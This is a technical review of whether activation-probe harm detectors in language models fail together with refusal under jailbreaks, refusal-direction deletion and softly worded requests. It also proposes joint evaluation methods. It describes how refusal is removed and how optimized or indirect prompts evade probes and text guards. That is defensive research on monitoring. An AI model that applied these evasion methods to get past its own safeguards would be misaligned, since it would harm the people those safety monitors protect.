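To test cause and effect without changing the prompt, they multiplied the activity of the suppressing features by eight. The target features' activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they amplified random features. Restoring a single feature under a jailbreak rarely brought refusal back, which suggests that refusal depends on several features.

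Swain and Dutta argue that ordinary activation probes can't detect features that have gone silent. This is true of probes that read only feature activity, but most harm probes read the residual stream. Whether a feature becomes active depends on how strongly the stream points along that feature's input direction, which a linear probe could measure directly. In addition, most of the features they identified are in late layers, so their silence can't affect a probe in an earlier layer.

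A probe using measures of drive and suppression reportedly separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the difference in means did, with AUROCs of 0.788 versus 0.546 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.719 versus 0.453 in Qwen3 8B. The difference-in-means scores are close to chance and far below what other studies get from similar directions, though those studies often used easier prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ordinary probes miss the suppressed information.

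### Where a probe should read

A probe is most likely to still detect harm under jailbreaks that act after the model has represented the request as harmful, such as optimized suffixes, attacks on the start of the reply and some roleplay prompts. For these, the probe should read the request's own tokens, with any earlier turns of the conversation in the model's input. A probe at the template position is a poor independent check, because the signal there tends to fall along with refusal.

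Reading an earlier layer at the template position would make the score more independent of the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues found that the score was unrelated to that decision in roughly the first 40% of layers and increasingly tied to it after that. But they found no layer at either position where Latent Guard was both independent of refusal and better at detecting harm. Reading the request's tokens therefore detects somewhat less harm in ordinary traffic, but has a better chance of catching harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

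Persuasion and rewriting can weaken the harm signal in the request. Training a probe on more varied examples helps with persuasion, and a second probe on the reply can catch harm that becomes clear only as the model writes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a reply-side classifier on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens of a reply together instead of writing them one by one. The classifier's median score was 0.998 when the model complied with harmful requests and 0.008 when the model refused harmless ones, so it wasn't just detecting refusal. However, a tenth of those refusals scored above 0.917. Requests disguised as code remain the hardest case, because their harm signal is weak in the prompt and only moderate in the reply.

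All these results come from fixed sets of prompts or attacks not aimed at the probe, so they do not establish that the probe is secure. Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that attackers who optimize against an activation detector can evade it.

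## Do surviving probes detect harm, or only harmful-sounding words?

Harm probes can often still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after a model stops refusing, but they may only be detecting alarming words such as "bomb" or "poison". Removing refusal doesn't change the words in a prompt, and the model still has to represent them to answer. A probe that depends on those words would therefore keep working after almost any edit that leaves the model usable.

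A probe that detects only harmful-sounding words would offer little protection, because it would miss harmful requests in mild language and flag harmless ones that mention dangerous things. A word filter could do the same job without reading the model's activations.

The usual test prompts make it hard to rule out that the probes detect only harmful-sounding words. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on overtly alarming cues. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only words and word pairs detected toxic text and jailbreaks with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. Counting words also gave an AUROC of about 0.84 on the prompts that Lee and colleagues used.

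### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes linear probes as sophisticated keyword counters. The researchers trained probes to detect malicious intent, then removed the words that best predicted the label. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.10 ranks a malicious prompt above a benign one only a tenth of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and reversing the sign of every score would give 0.90. Some difference between the two groups therefore still affects the probe's scores, but in the wrong direction.

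Deleting words can cause such a reversal. Suppose a probe in effect adds 5 points for "bomb" and subtracts 2 for "explain" and 1 for "recipe". A malicious prompt with "explain" and "bomb" scores 3, and a benign one with "recipe" scores −1. Deleting "bomb" lowers the malicious prompt to −2, below the benign one. If every malicious prompt fell below every benign one in this way, AUROC would drop from 1.0 to 0.

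The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on those words, but weaker evidence that they ignored harm. Deleting "bomb" from a request for bomb-making instructions also deletes the harmful part, so even a perfect harm detector should lower its score. The paper's abstract does not specify how the researchers removed the words or whether the altered prompts were still malicious. A fairer test uses the same vocabulary in harmful and harmless prompts and changes only the intent. The researchers also built such prompts and report that these exposed further weaknesses in standard probes.

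### Sanitized prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's activation in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts.

A simple word-count method, naive Bayes, came close. It measures how common each word is in malicious and benign training prompts, then adds up the evidence from the words of a new prompt:

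score = log(P(malicious) / P(benign)) + Σ log(P(word | malicious) / P(word | benign))

The first term reflects how many training prompts are malicious and how many are benign. If "bomb" is 20 times as common in malicious prompts, each occurrence adds log 20, or about 3.0. A word that is five times as common in benign prompts subtracts about 1.6. Using single words and word pairs, the method reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95.

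The probes did much worse on new collections of prompts. After training on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, they caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so the probes may have learned to detect questions. Separating the familiar collections required little processing, since even first-layer probes reached accuracies of 94.2% to 97.9% in three models.

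To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as benign. When GPT-4o reworded some of these harmless prompts with different sentence structures, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%.

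This result contradicts the simplest version of the vocabulary objection, since a probe that only looked for "bomb" would have classified the bread prompt as benign. These probes seem to have relied heavily on the form of a request. They also responded to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The objection is therefore stronger if it covers surface features in general.

The probes may also have misclassified some sanitized prompts because of their odd wording. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose harmful prompts score 5, sanitized ones 2 and Alpaca prompts −5, with the threshold at zero. The probe flags every sanitized prompt, even though it scores every harmful prompt higher. An AUROC for original against sanitized prompts would have shown how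 well the probe separates the two.

Wang and colleagues also asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they used the original collections, and word counts alone can separate those almost as well. The sanitized prompts would have been a better test.

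### Detection without refusal

If surface features are enough to separate the prompts, a probe can work even on a model that hasn't learned refusal. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues more generally that models easily come to represent sensitive subjects in a way that probes can detect, and that later training mainly adds routing, which links the detected subject to a behavior such as refusing.

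Frank studied political censorship in nine open models. Probes separated 24 questions about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government from 24 matched questions about other subjects with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. In Qwen3 8B, probes that separated food from technology did the same. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% from the third layer onward.

Shuffled labels work because the probe has far more weights than training examples. Fitting 48 prompts exactly means solving 48 equations:

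w · x₁ = y₁, …, w · x₄₈ = y₄₈

Here each y is a label and w contains 4,096 unknown weights. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any labels, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the model represents the concept.

On prompts left out of training, probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate, while those trained on the true labels were 73% to 100% accurate across eight models. When Frank left out one political subject at a time and tested the probe on it, average accuracy was 93.8% to 100% at each model's best layer. The shuffled-label problem therefore doesn't undermine harm probes that work on new prompts. The food-and-technology comparison still matters, because a probe could succeed on new prompts by detecting their topic.

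As evidence for routing, Frank cites models that behave differently even though probes work on all of them. Yi-1.5 9B never refused the political questions in English. In four other models, deleting the political direction eliminated refusals, while deleting a random direction, or one for sentiment or formality, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. But the comparison is weak for some of the models, which refused only 4% to 6% of prompts before any deletion. Qwen3 8B also began to confuse historical events after the political direction was deleted, which suggests that the direction included knowledge as well as routing.

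On this account, a probe should survive abliteration because the edit breaks the routing but leaves detection in place. Lee and colleagues' results fit this prediction, since their base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as chat models did. But Frank studied censorship, so applying the account to harm probes is partly an analogy. An operator also has no reason to care whether detection comes from safety training, as long as the probe detects harm and not just a topic.

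### A weakness that refusal shares

Refusal itself depends partly on vocabulary. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding one unrelated alarming word to the end of a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points in eight models. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a model with standard safety training refused 98.7% of 150 harmful prompts, but also 94.7% of harmless prompts that used the same sensitive words.

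If a probe relies on the same harmful-sounding words that trigger refusal, a mildly worded harmful request could get past both safeguards, even if the probe's weights were perpendicular to the refusal direction.

A probe is most likely to survive the loss of refusal when it reads the request's own tokens, but it may also be most sensitive to vocabulary there. In Qwen3.5 4B, Zhang and colleagues compared activations after adding an alarming word with those after adding a neutral one. At the added word's token, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word. Just before the reply, in later layers, a component common to all the alarming words was larger. Chang and colleagues found that the identity of the instruction's last token explained scores along their harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs, so they decided not to compare that direction with the refusal direction.

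### Probes that beat word counts

Some probes clearly do better than word counts. Tsatsos trained probes and text-only classifiers on XSTest, where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. He also tested them on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. These are the AUROCs of his probes on four base models and of the best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of letters:

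| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |

The probes led by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench, where they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. They seem to use some information beyond the wording, though much of their advantage depends on the test set.

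Clearly outperforming the text-only classifier doesn't prove that a probe detects harm. The classifier learned from 450 prompts, while the language model had already learned from pretraining that "murder" and "kill" have similar meanings. A probe could therefore score higher by recognizing alarming words that weren't in its own training prompts. A probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer, would be a stronger baseline because the embeddings also encode some of these similarities in meaning.

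Llorente-Saguer's directions also separated harmful prompts from the hard harmless prompts in XSTest, with average AUROCs of at least 0.975. The harmful prompts came from other collections, so differences in style may have helped. In his March 2026 study, AdvBench and XSTest prompts separated perfectly in all six models, including the abliterated ones, but the full stops in AdvBench may explain this.

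### Harmless requests on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used a harder control, comparing harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. For example, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyze it for an authorized investigation share much of their vocabulary. Schwarz fitted difference-in-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, two of which were abliterated versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The threshold was set so that 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts scored above it.

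The probes separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes caught at least 94.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. In the abliterated Llama, they flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. False alarms on XSTest stayed low, so a good result there doesn't show that a probe can recognize legitimate requests about dangerous topics as harmless.

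The harmful request in a pair still scored higher than the harmless one 82.9% to 92.9% of the time. The AUROC is lower because it also compares requests from different pairs. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 8 and 6, and those about forged invoices score 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher within both pairs, but in only three of the four possible comparisons between a harmful and a harmless request, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the harmless malware request.

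The false-alarm rates are high partly because the threshold was chosen to catch nearly everything. But when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some matched pairs and tested them on others, the average of the false-alarm and miss rates was still 22.9% to 32.9%. Text-only classifiers also did worse on matched pairs than on the broad test. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs in three models, and these probes could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so those models' activations did contain the distinction.

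*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same weakness in probes that monitor text as it arrives, which often flag harmless prompts containing sensitive biological terms.

### Controls for an abliterated model

A simple model shows why standard prompts can hide a loss of harm information. Suppose a probe's average score is

h × harmful + v × alarming

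where "harmful" is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and "alarming" is 1 if the request contains alarming words and 0 otherwise. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Before abliteration, h is 2 and v is 3. Abliteration then destroys all the harm information, so h falls to 0, but v stays at 3:

| Prompts compared | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
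| Harmful with alarming words, harmless without | 0.9998 | 0.983 |
| Harmful and harmless with the same vocabulary | 0.921 | 0.500 |
| Harmful without alarming words, harmless with them | 0.240 | 0.017 |

On standard prompts, which resemble the first row, AUROC falls by less than 0.02 even though the probe can no longer detect harm at all. The real drops after abliteration were about this size or smaller, so on their own they can't rule out that the probes lost the ability to detect harm.

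One necessary control is a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that counts words and ignores their order. Abliteration doesn't change its scores because the text stays the same, so researchers can compare the probe's lead over it before and after. If the baseline's AUROC is 0.92 and the probe's falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the probe has lost two-thirds of its lead.

The test also needs harmless prompts that share the harmful prompts' vocabulary and topics, to measure false alarms at the probe's actual threshold. Harmful prompts without alarming words would measure recall on cases a word filter would miss. People should check that any rewritten prompts are still harmful, since a lower score would be correct if the rewriting had made them harmless.

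Schwarz tested two abliterated models on matched pairs but not the chat models they came from, so the results can't show whether abliteration made the probes more dependent on vocabulary. Researchers should also run the same prompts through the original chat models.

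## How can a probe be built and tested so that it does not fail together with refusal?

Whether a probe can make up for lost refusal depends first on who controls the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove refusal and not run the probe, and no probe design can prevent that. On a hosted model, the provider runs the probe and outsiders can't edit the weights, so the main threats are prompts that suppress refusal and the provider's own updates, which can accidentally shift the probe's scores.

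Fine-tuning services fall between these cases. A customer may be able to remove a hosted model's refusal by training it on harmful examples, but the provider still runs the probe and can check that it works on the new version before deploying it. Providers can also delete the refusal direction themselves to test how much the probe depends on it.

### The joint failure rate

On a hosted model, a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past both safeguards. The rate at which this happens is

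P(both fail) = P(refusal fails) × P(probe misses | refusal fails)

The last factor is the conditional miss rate, the share of harmful requests answered by the model that the probe misses. Standard tests measure the miss rate over all harmful requests, which equals the conditional rate only if the probe and refusal fail independently.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 50 of them, and the probe misses 10% of the 1,000. If the probe's misses are independent of the model's refusals, 5 of the 50 answered requests also get past the probe. If the probe misses 60% of the 50, 30 get past both safeguards. Its overall miss rate can still be 10%, because it may miss only 70 of the 950 requests that the model refuses. A probe that misses 20% of all harmful requests, independently of refusal, would let only 10 of the 50 through.

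A provider may not be able to measure the conditional rate from ordinary logs. As *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out, a guard that blocks a prompt also prevents the model from responding to it, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused. In one comparison, the guard's blocks rose from 28 to 98 while the model's refusals fell from 34 to 1. The total rose by only 37, so nearly half of the 70 extra blocks seem to have replaced refusals the model was already making. To measure the conditional rate, a provider has to run both the model and the probe on every test prompt, even when the probe flags it or the model refuses.

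### How often probes miss what models answer

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used a language model to write each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions, then sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma 4 31B. Gemma complied at least once with 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

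Karne set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. The last two columns, calculated from his rounded rates, compare how many of the 340 answered requests each detector missed with how many it would have missed if its failures were independent of the model's:

| Detector | Caught, refused requests | Caught, answered requests | Missed and answered, if independent | Missed and answered, actual |
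|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 194 | 269 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 187 | 265 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 190 | 258 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 289 | 326 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 204 | 252 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 156 | 180 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 139 | 153 |

The first three detectors use Gemma's activations, and the other four are separate models that read the text. All seven miss more of the answered requests than they would if their misses were independent of refusal failures, and the excess is largest for the three that use activations. AUROC is a poor indicator of this problem, since the linear probe's was 0.91.

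Two results suggest that the answered requests were not simply milder. When Karne graded the replies against the original requests, two automatic graders both found harmful answers to 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. The four text classifiers combined also had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones within every category of harm.

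This overlap occurred even though the linear probe reads the instruction position, at the last token of the request. Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the detectors all treating explicit wording as a sign of harm. Softer wording weakens the model's harm signal, so the model is more likely to answer and a probe is less likely to flag the request. The text classifiers have the same weakness, even though they never read Gemma's activations.

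A probe can fail together with refusal because its score partly reflects the model's decision, as Latent Guard's does at the template position, or because the same wording causes both the probe and the model to misclassify a prompt. Moving the probe to another position can fix the first problem but not the second.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which a language model uses to generate the training examples.

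A linear probe screens all traffic, reading activations from every layer while the model processes the request and writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a first threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives 0.05% as the rate for harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged.

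The evidence that the probe and the text classifier complement each other comes from about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Claude's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less strongly with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the test data, but this probably had little effect, because equal weights worked almost as well.

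A probe can complement a text classifier and still fail when refusal fails. Suppose the probe and the classifier often disagree about requests the model refuses, but both miss most of the harmful requests it answers. Their scores would be only weakly correlated, but adding the probe would do little to stop the harmful requests that get past refusal.

The paper doesn't report the probe's miss rates separately for refused and answered requests, so it can't show whether the probe fails independently of refusal. It does test the combined system, because attackers had to get past both the model's refusal and the classifiers. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. This is strong evidence about how well the whole system resists prompt attacks, but not about how the probe would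 perform if an update weakened refusal.

Anthropic argues in its summary that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. Karne's results are a reason for caution, because softening a request was enough to lower Gemma's internal harm signal.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini that use activations from the user's input, taken at a single layer halfway through the model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In a two-stage version, the probe alone classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the rest. Using Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a slightly lower estimated error than using it on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty is large.

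The two classifiers have different weaknesses. The researchers' selected probe missed 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. When another model hid the request in a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. An automatic rater confirmed that the responses to the story prompts were harmful. But the main results give no matching miss rate for requests that Gemini refuses, so they don't show whether the probe fails independently of refusal either.

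### Where the probe reads

Reading the request's own tokens requires no extra computation, but in tests by Mishra and colleagues, probes that did this caught no more reworded harmful prompts overall than refusal did. The models refused only 4.7% of persuasively worded requests, and most activation detectors caught more, up to 26% at the instruction position. But the models refused 64.8% of requests with misspellings, slang and similar changes, and most detectors at the instruction position caught fewer.

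A probe can be useful even if its recall is no better than refusal's. If each catches 32% of harmful prompts, together they catch 32% if they catch the same ones, but 54% (1 − 0.68²) if they fail independently. Using both also causes more false alarms, because each safeguard stops some harmless requests that the other would allow.

Another option is to append a question about harm to the request and fit a probe to the model's activation at the end of the question. Cunningham and colleagues did this in the earlier study of low-compute classifiers, using text that asked whether a request sought harmful biological information. They estimated that this added 3% to the main model's computing, compared with about 0.1% for an ordinary probe. The resulting score might depend less on whether the model is about to refuse, but they didn't test this.

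A probe on the reply has the most to detect when refusal fails, unless the model disguises the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer classifiers that read the reply together with the request. The costs are that some harmful text may reach the user before the alarm, and that checking repeatedly creates more chances of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for n independent checks, each with false-positive rate p:

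P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten checks at 1% each, the chance is 9.6%. An operator should therefore set the threshold using whole conversations instead of single checks.

### Which layers and directions it uses

Using several layers can improve detection. In the tests for Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The extra computation is negligible. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

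More layers don't make a probe more independent of refusal, though. If wₗ are the probe's weights at layer l and xₗ is the activation there, deleting the refusal direction r̂ at every layer directly reduces the score by

Σₗ (wₗ · r̂)(r̂ · xₗ)

Small overlaps at many layers can add up if they have the same sign. Late layers at the template position are particularly likely to contribute, because they represent the coming refusal. An operator can calculate this sum from stored activations before installing the probe.

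The operator can remove the direct effect by deleting the refusal direction from the training activations, so that the probe learns not to rely on it. Earlier tests on stored activations suggest that this barely reduces accuracy on the request's tokens but reduces it considerably at the template position. Deleting the direction doesn't prevent indirect effects, so the operator also has to check on a running model that removing refusal leaves the probe's reading unchanged, which is the half of representational independence that a harm probe needs. Training on activations from both the original model and a copy with refusal removed might help with these effects too, but it would require a second pass over the training data, and there don't appear to be any published tests of such a probe. A model can also have several refusal directions, and a prompt can still weaken whatever direction the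 probe uses. Training harm and refusal to rise together, as HARC does, may make them harder to separate.

### Refitting the probe or running it on another model

Resetting the threshold after each model change needs only harmless prompts, while refitting the probe also needs labelled harmful ones. The training set can be small. Google's researchers used about 3,200 prompts, though including very long ones made training 22 times as expensive. Refitting helps only after changes that the operator knows about, and it doesn't protect against later jailbreak prompts.

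The operator can also run the probe on an unedited copy of the model. The copy reads the same request, but another model writes the reply, so removing refusal from that model can't change the probe's score. The operator also doesn't have to refit the probe each time that model is updated. However, the copy is still vulnerable to jailbreaks and indirect wording, and the operator has to protect it from edits.

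Running the probe on a separate copy of the original model gives up much of a probe's computational advantage, because the system has to process the request twice. The copy doesn't need to generate text and can stop at the layer the probe reads, so a probe halfway through the model needs about half the usual computation on the prompt. The copy also needs memory for the layers it runs. If the changed model differs from the original only by a LoRA adapter, the operator can use one set of weights for both and switch the adapter off for the probe's pass.

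### Adding a text classifier

A separate text classifier is safe from edits to the main model, but running a large one on all traffic adds about 25% to computing costs in the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues. With two stages, the total is

cost = probe cost + f × classifier cost

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the probe sends on. With their illustrative probe cost of 0.1% and an f of 5.5%, the total is about 1.5%. Anthropic reports an overhead of roughly 1% for its own system.

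Running the text classifier only on requests that the probe sends on saves compute, but a harmful request that scores below the probe's first threshold never reaches the classifier. If the probe sends on 70% of the harmful requests that get past refusal, and the classifier catches 90% of those, the system catches 63% of the harmful requests that get past refusal. Lowering the first threshold raises the share the system can catch, but it also uses more compute because more harmless requests go to the classifier.

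Karne also found that combining detectors helped little with softly worded requests. The best single detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With the combined false-positive rate held to 1%, no pair did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when an alarm from either detector was enough to flag a request. Averaging two detectors' scores did better for only one of 21 pairs, which missed 133. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent. These results show that a second classifier can miss the same requests as the first. They don't contradict Anthropic's results, which came from different detectors and attacks.

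Better training data may help more. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each written at all three levels of explicitness. On new requests that Gemma had answered in their indirect version, recall rose from 24% to 89% at the same 1% threshold. But false alarms on harmless XSTest questions containing alarming words also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%. When he wrote only the harmful requests at all three levels, the classifier learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of indirect harmless requests. He didn't try this training on activation probes.

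### A joint test

A test of whether refusal and a probe fail together needs two parts, one that changes the model and one that changes the prompts. In the first part, researchers fit a probe and set its threshold on the original model, then delete the refusal direction and run the same harmful and harmless prompts again. If the deletion works, the model answers nearly everything, so P(refusal fails) is close to 1 and the joint failure rate almost equals the probe's miss rate.

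Invented results show how the comparisons separate the causes of a failure:

| Direction deleted | Probe weights | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | Original | 1% | 90% |
| Random | Original | Original | 1% | 89% |
| Refusal | Original | Original | 0.2% | 40% |
| Refusal | Original | Reset | 1% | 70% |
| Refusal | Refitted | New | 1% | 88% |

Here the deletion lowers the installed probe's recall by 50 points. Resetting the threshold recovers 30 points, and refitting the weights recovers another 18. The last 2 points may reflect harm information that a linear probe can no longer use. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* similarly bases the remedy for refusal on whether the harm representation is damaged. If it is, the model needs more or better safety data. If it is intact, the repair should target how the model uses it.

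Deleting a random direction shows how much of the loss would follow from deleting any direction. This usually changes very little, so a fairer control also includes directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the refusal direction.

The second part leaves the model unedited and uses prompts that get past refusal, including jailbreaks, persuasive framing and indirect wording. For each kind of prompt, researchers should report the probe's recall separately on refused and answered requests, using a threshold they set beforehand on other prompts. Both parts need harmless requests that match the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, and a judge who reads whole replies instead of searching for stock phrases.

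The prompts and their format also have to stay the same throughout. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, OLMo-3's refusal rate before any edit was 25%, 57.5% or 62%, depending on the requests and the test set-up, so someone comparing results across set-ups could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the edit.

The threshold needs enough harmless prompts behind it. For 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is no higher than α, Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples as

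m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

The minimum is 59 harmless examples for a 5% limit on false alarms and 299 for a 1% limit. With only that many, the threshold has to equal the highest harmless score, which may leave recall very low, so a useful test needs more examples. Gao's experiments on an AI agent exposed to malicious instructions in its tools' output show why the threshold matters. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

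Estimating the conditional miss rate also requires many answered requests. If a probe misses 30 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to about plus or minus five points requires roughly 370 answered requests. If the model answers only 5% of harmful prompts, getting that many requires testing about 7,400 prompts.
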